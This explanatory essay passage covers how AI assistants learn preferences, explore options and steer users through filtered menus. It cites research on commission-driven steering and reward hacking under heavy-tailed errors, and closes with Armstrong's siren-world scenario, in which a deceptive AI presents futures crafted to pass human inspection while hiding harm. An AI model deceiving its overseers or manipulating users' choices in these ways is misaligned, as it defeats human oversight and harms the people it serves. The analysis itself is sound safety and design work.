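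The new method therefore seems useful for filtered menus, where strong options often appear together. But the simulated users made up to 500 choices each, far more than most people make in one app, and the method had complete records of their menus. Krause and Oosterhuis haven't yet tested it on real choices.

### What a perfect correction recovers

Suppose the designer has years of picks from random menus, knows which dishes the man noticed, and uses the right model of his errors. She will then know what drives his picks, but she still won't know his long-run ranking.

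In Dean's lunch example, the sums of the long-run score u and the temptation score v are 4 for the salad, 3 for the fish and 5 for the burger. If the man's picks follow these sums with some random error, the designer can recover the differences between the sums and correctly predict that he picks the burger most often. A second man who feels no temptation and has long-run scores of 4, 3 and 5 would pick each dish exactly as often from every possible menu, so no record of picks can distinguish the two men. Removing the burger from the menu would benefit the first man but deprive the second of his favorite dish.

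The designer needs a different kind of evidence to separate u from v. Anwar and colleagues propose using ratings, because they assume people think more about an option's lasting value when they rate it than when they choose it. Suppose the first man's picks follow 0.5u + 0.5v and his ratings follow 0.8u + 0.2v. The burger, with u = 1 and v = 4, then scores 2.5 for picks and 1.6 for ratings, and no other values of u and v fit both scores. The designer would have to estimate these weights too. If temptation influenced his ratings as much as his picks, the ratings would not help separate u from v.

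People also tend to rate only what they have picked, so the filter affects which ratings the designer gets. Answers about whole categories, such as soups or noodles, can be skewed in a similar way if people answer mostly about popular ones. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) simulated such questions using real music ratings in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*. In one version, weighting each answer by 1 divided by the chance of receiving it cut the average error in predicted ratings from 1.30 to 0.83 points.

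## Choosing menus so that the person's picks teach the assistant

Correcting old records can't show how much the man with the delivery app would like a dish he has never seen. But while he is using the app, the designer can choose menus that help her find out.

The assistant repeatedly estimates how much the person likes each option, filters the options into a menu, observes the pick and updates its estimates. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes the same loop in assistants built on language models, which infer each person's preferences from past interactions and feedback, then act on those preferences. The loop corrects some mistakes by itself but can leave others in place forever.

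### How a good dish disappears

Suppose the app has four dishes and shows him two each evening. If he wants neither, he cooks at home, which has a weight of 1 in the logit model. The app starts with guesses of the dishes' weights based on other customers. Each month, it shows the two dishes with the highest estimated weights, then updates each one's estimate by dividing the number of times he picked it by the number of evenings he cooked at home. The expected results are as follows.

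| Month | Menu | Picks in 30 evenings | Noodles | Salad | Pizza | Dumplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Pizza, noodles | 6 pizza, 18 noodles, 6 cooked | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Noodles, salad | 15 noodles, 10 salad, 5 cooked | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Noodles, salad | 15 noodles, 10 salad, 5 cooked | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Noodles, salad | 15 noodles, 10 salad, 5 cooked | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
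| True weight | | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The app's initial estimates were too high for three dishes, and it corrected all of them within two months because dishes with high estimates get onto the menu. Its estimate for dumplings was too low, so they never appeared and the app got no evidence about them. On a menu of dumplings and noodles, he would have ordered dumplings 18 times and cooked only 3 times.

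By the third month, the app predicts the user's picks from its own menus perfectly, so the designer would see no sign of a problem. More months of the same menus wouldn't help. With a soft filter, the user might search for dumplings himself, but only if he thinks of them.

### From simulations to live systems

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied a stronger kind of loop, in which seeing an item also changes how much a person likes it. In their simulation, every click or pass slightly shifted the person's interest in that item. Each system showed five items at a time, and all but the one that chose at random quickly narrowed to the same five. A system with perfect knowledge of the person's interests narrowed faster than two learning algorithms that still tried items whose appeal was uncertain, so better predictions alone don't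 solve the problem. Random choice slowed the drift in interests but didn't stop it. In this model, preventing the drift requires a steady supply of new items, so that no single item appears too often.

Later simulations are more realistic but still rely on assumptions about how people choose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories and regularly retrained the recommender on the simulated choices. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied habits. But when the researchers held that rate fixed and followed people over time, each person's variety fell under every recommender they tested. The difference between these two comparisons may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some of the decline may come from the simulation's assumption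 that people who ignore the recommendations choose mainly among popular items and their own past purchases.

Live systems provide evidence that exploration, showing options partly to learn about them, can weaken the feedback loop. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) reserved places for new and rarely seen videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. A video discovered by one group of viewers can also spread in the other, so an ordinary A/B test would have missed much of the benefit. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the viewers between the two groups. Over three months, about 50% more videos in the exploration group attracted at least 10,000 positive reactions after their reserved exposure ended.

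In a separate test, hiding a random part of the catalog reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over four weeks. Together, the two results suggest that exploration eventually benefits viewers. But the viewers who sit through an untested video aren't necessarily the ones who benefit from what the platform learns, whereas a personal assistant usually tries untested options on the same person who benefits from what it learns.

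Language models can suggest options that a platform's own records would not. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that even models built for exploration stay inside the feedback loop if they learn only from changes of interest already recorded in the system. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tested a new source of recommendations on the Chinese shopping app Dewu, using a language model to infer people's potential interests from their searches. Of the items from this source, 26.5% were novel to the person, compared with 14.2% of items shown to the control group. The share rose to 16.2% for the app's other sources, probably because those sources learned from people's clicks on the new suggestions.

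### Preselection bandits

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, where each try brings a payoff and some information. *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model* (Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2019) adapts the problem to filtering. In each round, the algorithm chooses a menu, the person picks from it, and the algorithm learns only from the pick.

The person picks each option in proportion to its weight, as in the logit model, and gets a value equal to that weight. The average value of a menu S is therefore

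R(S) = (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights).

The algorithm's *regret* for a round is the R of the best menu minus the R of the menu it showed. Leaving aside the option of cooking, the two-dish menus drawn from the four dishes compare as follows.

| Menu | Average value | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Dumplings, pizza | 5.29 | 0 |
| Dumplings, noodles | 5.00 | 0.29 |
| Dumplings, salad | 5.00 | 0.29 |
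| Noodles, salad | 2.60 | 2.69 |
| Noodles, pizza | 2.50 | 2.79 |
| Salad, pizza | 1.67 | 3.62 |

The best menu pairs his favorite with his least favorite, as with Alice's routes. Bengs and Hüllermeier prove that the best menu of a fixed size consists of the favorite and other options from the top and bottom of the ranking. If the algorithm can also choose the size, the best menu contains only the favorite.

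A common bandit strategy is to treat each uncertain option as if it were as good as it plausibly could be, then show the options that rank highest. This fails for menus of a fixed size because it tends to leave out weak options, which may belong on the best menu. Bengs and Hüllermeier's algorithm instead draws a random value from each option's plausible range and shows the menu that would be best if those values were true. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds doubles the total regret and halves the average per round. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

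Their second algorithm, which handles menus of any length, might have put the dumplings on the menu. It starts with every option in a pool and estimates how likely each is to beat the current leader. In the version they tested, if the plausible range for an option is 30% to 60%, a third of that range is above 50%, so the algorithm adds the option to the menu with probability one third. A dish with no record has an even chance of appearing. If the whole range falls below 50%, the algorithm drops the option for good.

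The theory assumes that a person's tastes don't change. If they do, permanently dropping an option is risky. The theory also treats whatever the person picks most often as best for them, even if it is an unhealthy choice like a cheeseburger.

### Why near-equals teach more

If he picks dumplings over pizza, the designer learns little, because he would do so six times out of seven. His choice between dumplings and noodles is harder to predict and therefore tells her more. In the logit model, the information that one pick from a menu of two gives about the difference between the options' scores is

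information = p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that he picks the first option. This is 0.12 for dumplings and pizza and 0.22 for dumplings and noodles. It is highest at 0.25, when he is equally likely to pick either. If he picks one option 95% of the time, the designer needs about five times as many picks to measure the difference as precisely.

The menu that is best for him tonight therefore differs from the one that teaches the assistant the most. But showing noodles instead of pizza beside the dumplings lowers the average value by only 0.29. When two options are almost equally good, he loses little by picking the worse one.

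The designer can't find near-equals from estimated scores alone. The app's estimates of 3 for noodles and 0.5 for dumplings imply that he would pick noodles six times out of seven, so a rule that selected dishes with similar scores would leave the dumplings out. The app also has to record how uncertain each estimate is. The 0.5 is only a guess, based on no picks, and a test could change it a lot. But if he has already split a hundred picks evenly between two dishes, another pick between them would add little.

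### What a test costs the person

Suppose the app replaces the salad with dumplings on three evenings a month. If the estimate of 0.5 were right, he would cook on 22% of those evenings instead of 17%, or about one extra evening every six months. He would also not have the salad as an option on the evenings he wanted it.

He has a 65% chance of picking dumplings at least twice in those three evenings if the true weight is 6, but only a 3% chance if it is 0.5. One month of tests is therefore quite likely to reveal the mistake at little loss to him, and correcting it would benefit him every month afterward.

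But a real catalog has thousands of dishes, so he can't test them all. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, compared two ways of choosing what to test on the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. One used items that the system had scored highly in the past 30 days but never shown, because other items took their places. This raised the number of new categories people encountered by 3.47% without reducing video views. The other chose unfamiliar items at random and had no significant effect on either measure.

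They attribute this to the system knowing too little about a person's taste for unfamiliar categories. It overestimated clicks on such items by about 15%, compared with 4% for familiar ones. Choosing high-scoring items is safer, but this method would never offer the dumplings, whose score is too low to make the list. It also didn't help the least active users, who have few high-scoring items that the system hasn't already shown them. Random tests may be worth running even if they add little to the average person's experience, because they can reveal options that the assistant has wrongly scored low.

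*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how much to explore. It reports a 20-day experiment on the gaming platform Roblox, which tests different thumbnail images for each game. The system gave each new thumbnail either a 3% or a 10% chance of beating the current leader when it first appeared. About 72% of new thumbnails eventually won in both cases. The old method discarded all earlier data whenever a thumbnail arrived, and 64.1% of its views went to thumbnails that eventually lost. The new method cut this to 52.1% at the 3% setting and 50.6% at 10%.

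Roblox chose 10%, partly because it found winners faster and partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards. The second reason is unrelated to what is best for players. The figures also come from a system that learns from millions of people, whereas one man with 30 dinners a month would provide about one test a month at 3% and three at 10%.

### Learning from choices between menus

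Even if the app explores perfectly, it learns only what he picks, and his picks depend on both his long-run ranking u and his temptation ranking v. To separate the two, the app can ask him on Sunday which of two menus he wants for Wednesday.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, adding fish to Dean's salad-only lunch menu lowers the menu's value from 4 to 3, so the fish must tempt him by 1 more than the salad does. Adding the burger instead lowers it to 1, the value of the burger alone. The designer can infer from this that Dean expects to give in, but not how strong the temptation is. His picks reveal its strength by showing that the burger's total score, u + v, is 1 higher than the salad's. Since the burger's u is 3 lower, its v must be 4 higher.

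*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) similarly finds that combining choices between menus with picks from them identifies preferences more precisely. But if the app always grants his wish for a menu without the burger, it will never observe what he would pick if the burger were there. Toussaert solved this problem by sometimes giving people a menu they had not ranked first. The app could occasionally do the same, with his permission. It could also offer him a small discount for accepting the menu with the burger, to learn how much he cares about keeping the burger off the menu.

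This method can detect temptations that never show up in picks. In the experiment *Information and Temptation* (2023), participants could learn whether their decision to claim a bonus had reduced a donation to charity. Almost half ranked the menus as if they were tempted by information they didn't want, but only a small share of them then chose inconsistently.

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* notes that a person may want a shorter menu to avoid regretting the options he turned down, so wanting one doesn't prove that he is tempted. The method also works only if he can foresee his own behavior, and Le Yaouanq found in an experiment that many people are at least partly naive about this. A man who wrongly expects to resist the burger may see no reason to remove it, so the app should compare his Sunday choices with what he later orders.

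### What direct questions can and can't do

Asking him how much the burger tempts him would be quicker. But Toussaert notes that when people are asked what a restriction would be worth to them, they may answer carelessly because nothing depends on it, they can't offer more than they can afford, and they may misjudge their own self-control. A real choice between menus gives people a reason to answer carefully, but they may still misjudge their self-control.

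Questions work better for simple facts. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, works out which menus reveal which facts about someone who always picks his favorite option. One menu with all four dishes and cooking at home reveals his favorite dish, if he likes any of them better than cooking. Four questions, each comparing one dish with cooking, reveal every dish he would accept. But no set of menus reveals his two best acceptable dishes without revealing something else about his ranking. A designer who wants to collect as little personal information as possible should therefore ask for his favorite dish or for every dish he would accept.

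Questions are especially useful for new customers, who have no history. Gupta and colleagues add that people are generally willing to clarify their preferences when asked.

### When the person has to train the assistant

So far, the designer has been trying to learn what the person wants. If the designer is instead trying to keep the person on the app, the person has to do the teaching. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who try to steer an algorithm that maximizes engagement. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' work, a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to engage, and an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long.

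In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer, so the algorithm favors them. If enough other listeners also want calm music, the algorithm may offer it anyway. Otherwise, she has to refuse the singer's songs to show what she wants, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

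If calm music is worth r(b) to her and the singer's music r(a), refusing pays off only if she looks ahead further than

r(b) / [r(b) − r(a)]

interactions. For example, if calm music is worth 10 and the singer's 8, she has to look more than five interactions ahead. Refusing costs her 8 now and gains her 2 each time afterward, so she needs four later interactions to make up for the one she refused. If the singer's music were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 interactions ahead. If she isn't that patient, she keeps listening, and the algorithm keeps playing the singer.

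A button for showing disinterest can reduce this burden, even if clicking it takes some effort. It lets her show what she wants without refusing the singer's music entirely. If clicking takes 1 unit of effort and she normally listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. An easier click would reduce it further. The button helps less when people spend much longer on the tempting content than on the content they prefer.

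In the model, she knows what each kind of music is worth to her, and the algorithm can work out how people like her behave. Real people and algorithms also have to learn these things, so the exact horizons aren't predictions. But the model shows why a designer shouldn't treat continued use as consent, since the user may only have found it too burdensome to object. A designer who isn't maximizing engagement can remove most of this burden by asking the user what the session is for and acting on the answer.

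### A schedule for the delivery app

These results don't establish one best schedule, but the following is a reasonable start.

| When | What the app does |
|---|---|
| First week | Asks which foods he can't or won't eat and what he wants left off the menu, then shows him varied dishes |
| Every month | Puts one test dish on a randomly chosen 10% of menus |
| Half of the tests | Uses dishes with high scores that he hasn't seen |
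| The other half | Draws at random from all the other dishes, including those with low scores |
| Every three months | Makes dropped dishes eligible for testing again and asks whether his long-run ranking has changed |

At ten percent, he gets about three tests a month, which is enough to notice a large mistake about one dish but not to check a whole catalog. The app should combine his results with those of customers who have similar tastes. It should stop testing a dish once several picks agree that he doesn't want it, and test less often if he starts leaving without ordering. Recording the probability of each menu makes the picks easier to interpret later and helps the designer test for steering.

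Some options should never be part of a random test. The app must not offer peanuts to someone allergic to them, and it shouldn't bring back the cheeseburger after he has asked not to see it, unless he has agreed to occasional exceptions.

The assistant should ask rather than infer when a wrong guess could do serious harm, when the person makes a decision too rarely for the assistant to learn from it, or when the person's picks fit two explanations that call for different menus. For example, if someone orders pizza every Friday, more Friday orders won't show whether they are giving in to temptation or enjoying a planned treat, but asking them on Sunday might.

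## How much control the final pick leaves the person

A designer who teaches the assistant what someone wants must also decide how it uses that knowledge. A filter that doesn't match a person's tastes can still help her by accident, as Alice's routes showed. The results are worse if the assistant steers her toward a particular option, for example because a seller pays a commission on it. She still makes the final pick, but that may give her little control.

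### How many options a filter can make win

Suppose a shopper could buy any of 1,000 pairs of shoes and has a fixed ranking of them. An assistant with access to her ranking shows her five pairs, and she always picks the one she ranks highest. The assistant can get her to pick the pair she ranks 700th, without telling her anything false, by showing it with four of the 300 pairs she ranks lower.

The assistant can lead her to pick any pair that has at least four below it in her ranking, by showing it with four of those. This fails only for her bottom four, because any menu of five that includes one of them also includes a pair she prefers. The assistant can therefore lead her to pick any one of 996 pairs out of the 1,000. In general, if a person picks the best of k options shown from m, a filter can make any of exactly m − k + 1 options the final pick.

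A longer menu does little to limit the assistant's control. With ten pairs on the menu, the assistant can still get the shopper to choose any of 991 of the 1,000 pairs, and with a hundred, any of 901. This control comes from selecting which pairs to show, more than from keeping the menu short. If the assistant chose five pairs at random, the best of them would rank about 167th on average in her full ranking. To promote a pair on a five-pair menu, the assistant doesn't need to know that whole ranking, only four pairs that she will surely like less, such as ugly shoes at a high price.

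Political institutions have used menus like this for centuries. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) describes a procedure in which a committee lists a few candidates for an office and one person chooses among them. The Catholic Church appoints bishops this way from lists of three. In one of the paper's examples, the committee ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and the chooser ranks them C, B, A, D.

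| Names on the list | Best list for the committee | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A, D | A |
| 3 | A, B, D | B |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | C |

Nobody wants D, but D's presence lets the committee get A from a list of two. If D withdrew, B would win.

Barberà and Coelho also compare the chooser's power to a veto. Choosing from a list of k names is like striking out k − 1 names before the committee chooses. The shopper with five pairs on her menu therefore has four vetoes. If she simply picks the best pair she sees, she in effect vetoes her four worst pairs. She would do better to veto the assistant's favorites. In the example, the chooser could threaten to appoint D if the committee lists A and D. If the committee believes the threat, it lists A and B instead, and B wins. Such threats are more believable when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly.

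### Refusing the menu

Being able to refuse the whole menu is a simpler safeguard. Suppose the shopper can turn down the menu and buy a pair she already has in mind, which she ranks 50th. The assistant can still influence which of the 49 better pairs she buys, but it can't leave her with anything worse than her 50th choice, however short the menu is.

The protection depends on how good the alternative is and how easily she can take it. If going elsewhere is so much trouble that she would settle for anything down to the 80th pair, the assistant can make any of the first 80 her final pick.

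*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies the same problem in public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes one, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $8 million, the voter will accept up to $12 million. If the fallback is zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million to avoid having no service.

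Before 1987, if Oregon voters rejected a school budget, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. A designer or regulator can similarly give shoppers more control without changing the filter, by keeping an ordinary search page easy to reach.

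The risk of losing the user can also change what an assistant shows. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model an assistant that has its own goal and can't observe the user's tastes. If the user has nowhere else to go and knows nothing about hidden items, the assistant does best by showing only the item it profits from most. If she has an outside option and the assistant can't observe how good that option is, hiding items is never the best strategy, because a hidden item might be the only one that would keep her.

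In the basic model, the assistant can't hide any items, but it chooses the order in which it presents them. It asks questions such as "Do you want this item, or something else?", and the user compares the item with the average value of the rest. She never ends up with an item worth less than the average of the full set, which is a much better guarantee than in the shoe example.

The assistant does best by randomizing which item it offers first, so a varying order doesn't show that an assistant is neutral. If three items earn it $10, $10 and $1, it should start with each of the $10 items half the time. This earns it at least 55% of what it could have earned if it had known the person's tastes. On Bocconi University's website, Banchio compares an assistant with a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, a recommendation some customers ignore.

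Being able to refuse an option protects a group less than it protects one person. Suppose three friends vote on restaurants. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. They have a booking at A, but their assistant is steering them to B. If it proposed B directly, two of the three would vote to keep A. Instead, it proposes C first, which beats A by two votes to one, and then B, which beats C by two to one.

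Even if the friends saw this coming and voted differently, the proposer could still get its favorite outcome. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that a proposer who can make one proposal after another gets its favorite outcome from any starting point, even when voters plan ahead, provided the voters' preferences meet a condition that holds when there is a rich range of policies to choose from. One person whose preferences run in a circle would have the same problem as the three friends.

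### Adding options and second opinions

The shopper can also add options of her own. If she finds a pair that she ranks 20th, she prefers only 19 others to it. She doesn't need to search hard, because the best of 20 pairs picked at random from the 1,000 would rank about 48th on average, which protects her about as well as the alternative ranked 50th.

A second assistant can help even if it is no more honest than the first. Suppose a shopper is choosing among 1,000 products, and each assistant promotes one without regard to her tastes. With one assistant, she ends up with a product that ranks about 500th on average by her own preferences. With two, she takes the better of the two promoted products, which ranks about 333rd on average. The second assistant doesn't help her if the same seller pays both to promote the same product.

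Competition can help more if the assistants respond to each other. Suppose one assistant has apartments worth 9, 7 and 4 to a tenant and earns more on the ones she values less. With no rival, it offers the one worth 4. If a rival could offer her an apartment worth 6, the first assistant has to offer the one worth 7 to beat it.

Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin prove in *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023) that if the proposers know each other's options, the person can get at least as much as the second-best proposer could have offered by accepting the best proposal. If two similar proposers each have 20 options, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the person loses at most about 0.05 on average compared with seeing all 40 options.

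The benefit of competition largely disappears if one proposer has much better options than its rivals. Competition can also fail completely if proposers don't know each other's options. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases in which each proposer offers its worst option for the person and none can gain by changing its offer alone. These cases require either proposers that differ from one another or a link between what is good for the proposer and what is good for the person. Commercial assistants could easily meet either condition.

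### Asking for more than the alternative

So far, the person has accepted anything better than her alternative. She can often do better by announcing a higher standard in advance and sticking to it. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a "principal" who decides which projects an "agent" may choose. The principal can check the chosen project but doesn't know what else was available.

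Their main example is a regulator who approves mergers. In it, a company could carry out either of two mergers, with these gains in millions of dollars.

| Merger | Company's profit | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Second | +5 | +3 | +8 |

If the regulator approves every merger with a positive total, the company proposes the first. If it approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the company has to propose the second, which has a higher total. But if the first merger is the only one possible, a regulator following the stricter rule blocks it and forgoes a gain of 6.

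Armstrong and Vickers (2008, working version) prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule always rejects some good ones. The principal loses almost nothing by rejecting a project that is barely worth having, and doing so may push the agent to a much better one. The best rule sets a minimum value for the principal that depends on how much the agent gains, and this minimum rises with the agent's gain when the principal cares only about his own payoff. Under some conditions, the principal should also approve a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from. Armstrong and Vickers suggest that the model could also describe people who limit their own future choices because their tastes will change, like the man who removes the cheeseburger on Sunday.

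To see how much a traveler can gain from a higher standard, suppose an assistant finds her ten hotels. Each hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to the commission it pays the assistant. The assistant proposes the hotel with the highest commission among those she would accept. If she would accept none of them, she gets nothing.

| Lowest value she accepts | Chance that a hotel qualifies | Average value if one does | Expected value |
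|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 75 | 75 |
| 73 | 96% | 86.5 | 83 |
| 90 | 65% | 95 | 62 |

If she could see all ten hotels, she would get 91 on average. With a minimum of 73, she gets 83 on average from an assistant that gives no weight to her interests.

### The guarantee for delegated search

In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study an agent who draws n options independently from the same source and proposes one to a person, who accepts it only if its value to her meets a minimum she has set. The best minimum varies from case to case, but they prove that she can always set one that gets her, on average, at least half of what she would get by choosing from all n options herself, no matter how much the agent's interests conflict with hers.

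The proof is short if values vary smoothly. She sets the minimum θ so that at least one option reaches it exactly half the time. In that half of cases she gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to her average. She may also get more than θ. Take any one option. At least half the time, none of the others qualifies, so if this option does, the agent has to propose it. She therefore gets, on average, at least half of the amount by which the best option exceeds θ. Together,

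expected value ≥ ½θ + ½ × (average excess of the best option over θ) ≥ ½ × (average value of the best option).

Kleinberg and Kleinberg found this result by connecting the problem to *prophet inequalities*, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one for good. The agent in effect goes through its options from favorite to least favorite and proposes the first one that meets the minimum. A gambler who takes the first prize above a fixed amount follows the same rule, so the known guarantees for gamblers also apply here.

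If the agent's interests are unrelated to the person's, the guarantee rises from 50% to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If she can also see how much the agent gains from its proposal, she can demand more of options that benefit the agent more. With many options, this raises the guarantee to about 75%. This is a practical reason to make assistants disclose their commissions, although shoppers need to respond by applying a stricter standard to options with higher commissions, not just by being vaguely suspicious.

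These guarantees are for the worst case. In the hotel example, the rule behind the 63% guarantee sets the minimum at about 90, and the traveler gets only 60. She would do better with a minimum of 73, but she can work that out only if she knows how hotel values vary.

### What an AI proposer changes

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that AI assistants can break. One is that the person knows roughly how many options the agent considered. Kleinberg and Kleinberg note that their rule requires this number but not the agent's payoffs. An AI system can search a thousand hotels as easily as ten. If it does and the traveler keeps her minimum at 73, the assistant uses the extra search to find higher commissions, and she gets about 87 on average, slightly more than before. With a minimum of 99, she would almost always have gotten a hotel worth 99 or more.

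The person also has to know what kinds of options exist. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* that, with a single proposer, no rule designed without this knowledge can guarantee any fixed share of the best option's value. A person can learn this gradually by using the same assistant many times, but not when using one only once, for example to choose a surgeon.

The theory also assumes that the options already exist, which *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) describes as a standard assumption in the field. This suits an assistant that searches existing hotels, but not one that writes itineraries, contracts or business plans. If such an assistant has access to the traveler's minimum acceptable value of 73, it can write a plan worth exactly 73 to her and otherwise design it to benefit its maker as much as possible. She would get exactly her minimum, so her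 best response is to set that minimum as high as the assistant can deliver.

The most important assumption is that she can check what a proposal is worth. A minimum of 73 doesn't protect her if the assistant can make a hotel worth 20 look like one worth 73. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work on cases where she can't check and has to approve or ban options in advance, based only on what such options are usually worth. No rule then guarantees her a fixed share of what she could have gotten by seeing every option. The same is true when she can check proposals but each check takes her time, effort or money.

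### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Refusing a menu and setting a minimum both fail if the person can't recognize a bad option. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an extreme case in his 2014 essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. A superintelligent AI designs possible futures for humanity, people inspect them, and the AI carries out whichever one they approve. The AI is secretly evil, but it can do harm only by choosing which futures to present.

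Such an AI would look for a *siren world*, a future that seems irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering. People can check only a tiny part of a future, so the AI has many places to hide the harm. It could even ensure that each doubt they investigate has a reassuring answer.

Armstrong then drops the assumption of an evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, a very wide search for futures that pass inspection could find one without anyone intending it. A more common danger is the *marketing world*, a future that wins because it is the best at seeming good. It has no deliberately hidden evil, but it may still be terrible. A truly good future is unlikely to win, because some of the features that make life good there won't impress an inspector. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing to show an observer the happiest population. One has free people who really are happy,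 but the other will probably score higher because it has puppets that it can make look as happy as it likes.

Adding more checks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If an automated test screens futures before people look at them, the search will find futures that pass the test and appeal to the people.

### How much appearance overstates value

The same effect appears in a simple model without superintelligence. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, where the value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The assistant picks the option with the highest score. Because value and error vary equally, an option's expected true value is half its score.

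| Options searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

On average, the top-scoring option is worth half its score no matter how many options are searched, but searching more still finds better ones. The person can improve on the top-scoring option if she knows something the score leaves out. If she could judge true value perfectly, her pick from the five highest-scoring options out of 1,000 would be worth about 2.9 on average, compared with 2.29 for the top-scoring one. If she relies on the same information the score is based on, letting her choose adds nothing, because she will pick the top-scoring option anyway.

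The results change if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning huge errors are rare but far more common than under the bell curve. For example, one product in a thousand might have hundreds of fake reviews. In the next table, the true values have the same distribution as before, but the errors come from a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Options searched | Typical score of the winner | Expected true value at that score |
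|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 117 | 0.03 |

An option picked at random has an expected value of 0, so almost all the benefit of searching is gone once the search covers a million options. True values in this model almost never exceed 5, so a score of 117 must come almost entirely from error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a related result about training language models with an imperfect reward in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the reward's errors have heavy tails, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful than it was before this training.

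The danger depends on whether the options' true values or the errors in their scores have the heavier tail. If the true values do, as the returns on inventions might, the highest score is good evidence of an exceptional option. To check for this danger, a designer can have experts carefully assess a sample of options at different scores. If true value stops rising with the score, or starts to fall, the assistant is searching too hard for high scores.

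### Searching less

Armstrong's remedies are to search less or to stop looking for the highest score. One method is *satisficing*, in which people decide what counts as acceptable and then choose at random among the options that qualify. Suppose 10,000 out of a million futures are acceptable, and ten of those are siren worlds with the highest scores. Picking the top score always leads to a siren world, while picking an acceptable future at random does so one time in a thousand.

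In the model with heavy-tailed errors, picking at random among options that score at least 2.5 gives an expected true value of about 0.9, whether the assistant searched a thousand options or a million. Picking the top-scoring option would give about 0.3 with a thousand options and 0.03 with a million. But with bell-curve errors, the random pick gives about 1.5, well below the 2.29 expected from the top scorer out of 1,000. Satisficing in this way is therefore worthwhile only if very high scores are suspect.

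The other method is to limit how many options the assistant searches. Armstrong acknowledges that a thousand random futures are unlikely to include a siren world but also unlikely to include a good one. He suggests limiting the search to realistic decisions. For example, 25 yes-or-no choices produce about 33 million possible futures, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance but enough to include an acceptable one. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable future the search finds, and Armstrong preferred this to his own idea of choosing the best of a fixed number of futures.

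These remedies work against accidents but not against an opponent who supplies the options. Picking an acceptable future at random is no protection if a hostile AI wrote them all. Armstrong makes a similar exception for his 25 decisions, which are safe only if none of them involves switching on an AI that is trying to pass inspection. In a shopping assistant, the limit has to apply to the sellers' options as well as the assistant's search, since a seller can test thousands of descriptions and submit the most persuasive one.

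One reader of the essay doubted that anyone could search through whole futures, because no computer could simulate them. Armstrong replied that people might still ask an AI to show the consequences of a single plan and then approve it, which is enough for a siren world to arise. The reader also thought a hostile AI would more likely just pretend to be friendly. That would be simpler than designing a false paradise, but it is the same kind of deception, with the AI misrepresenting itself instead of a future.

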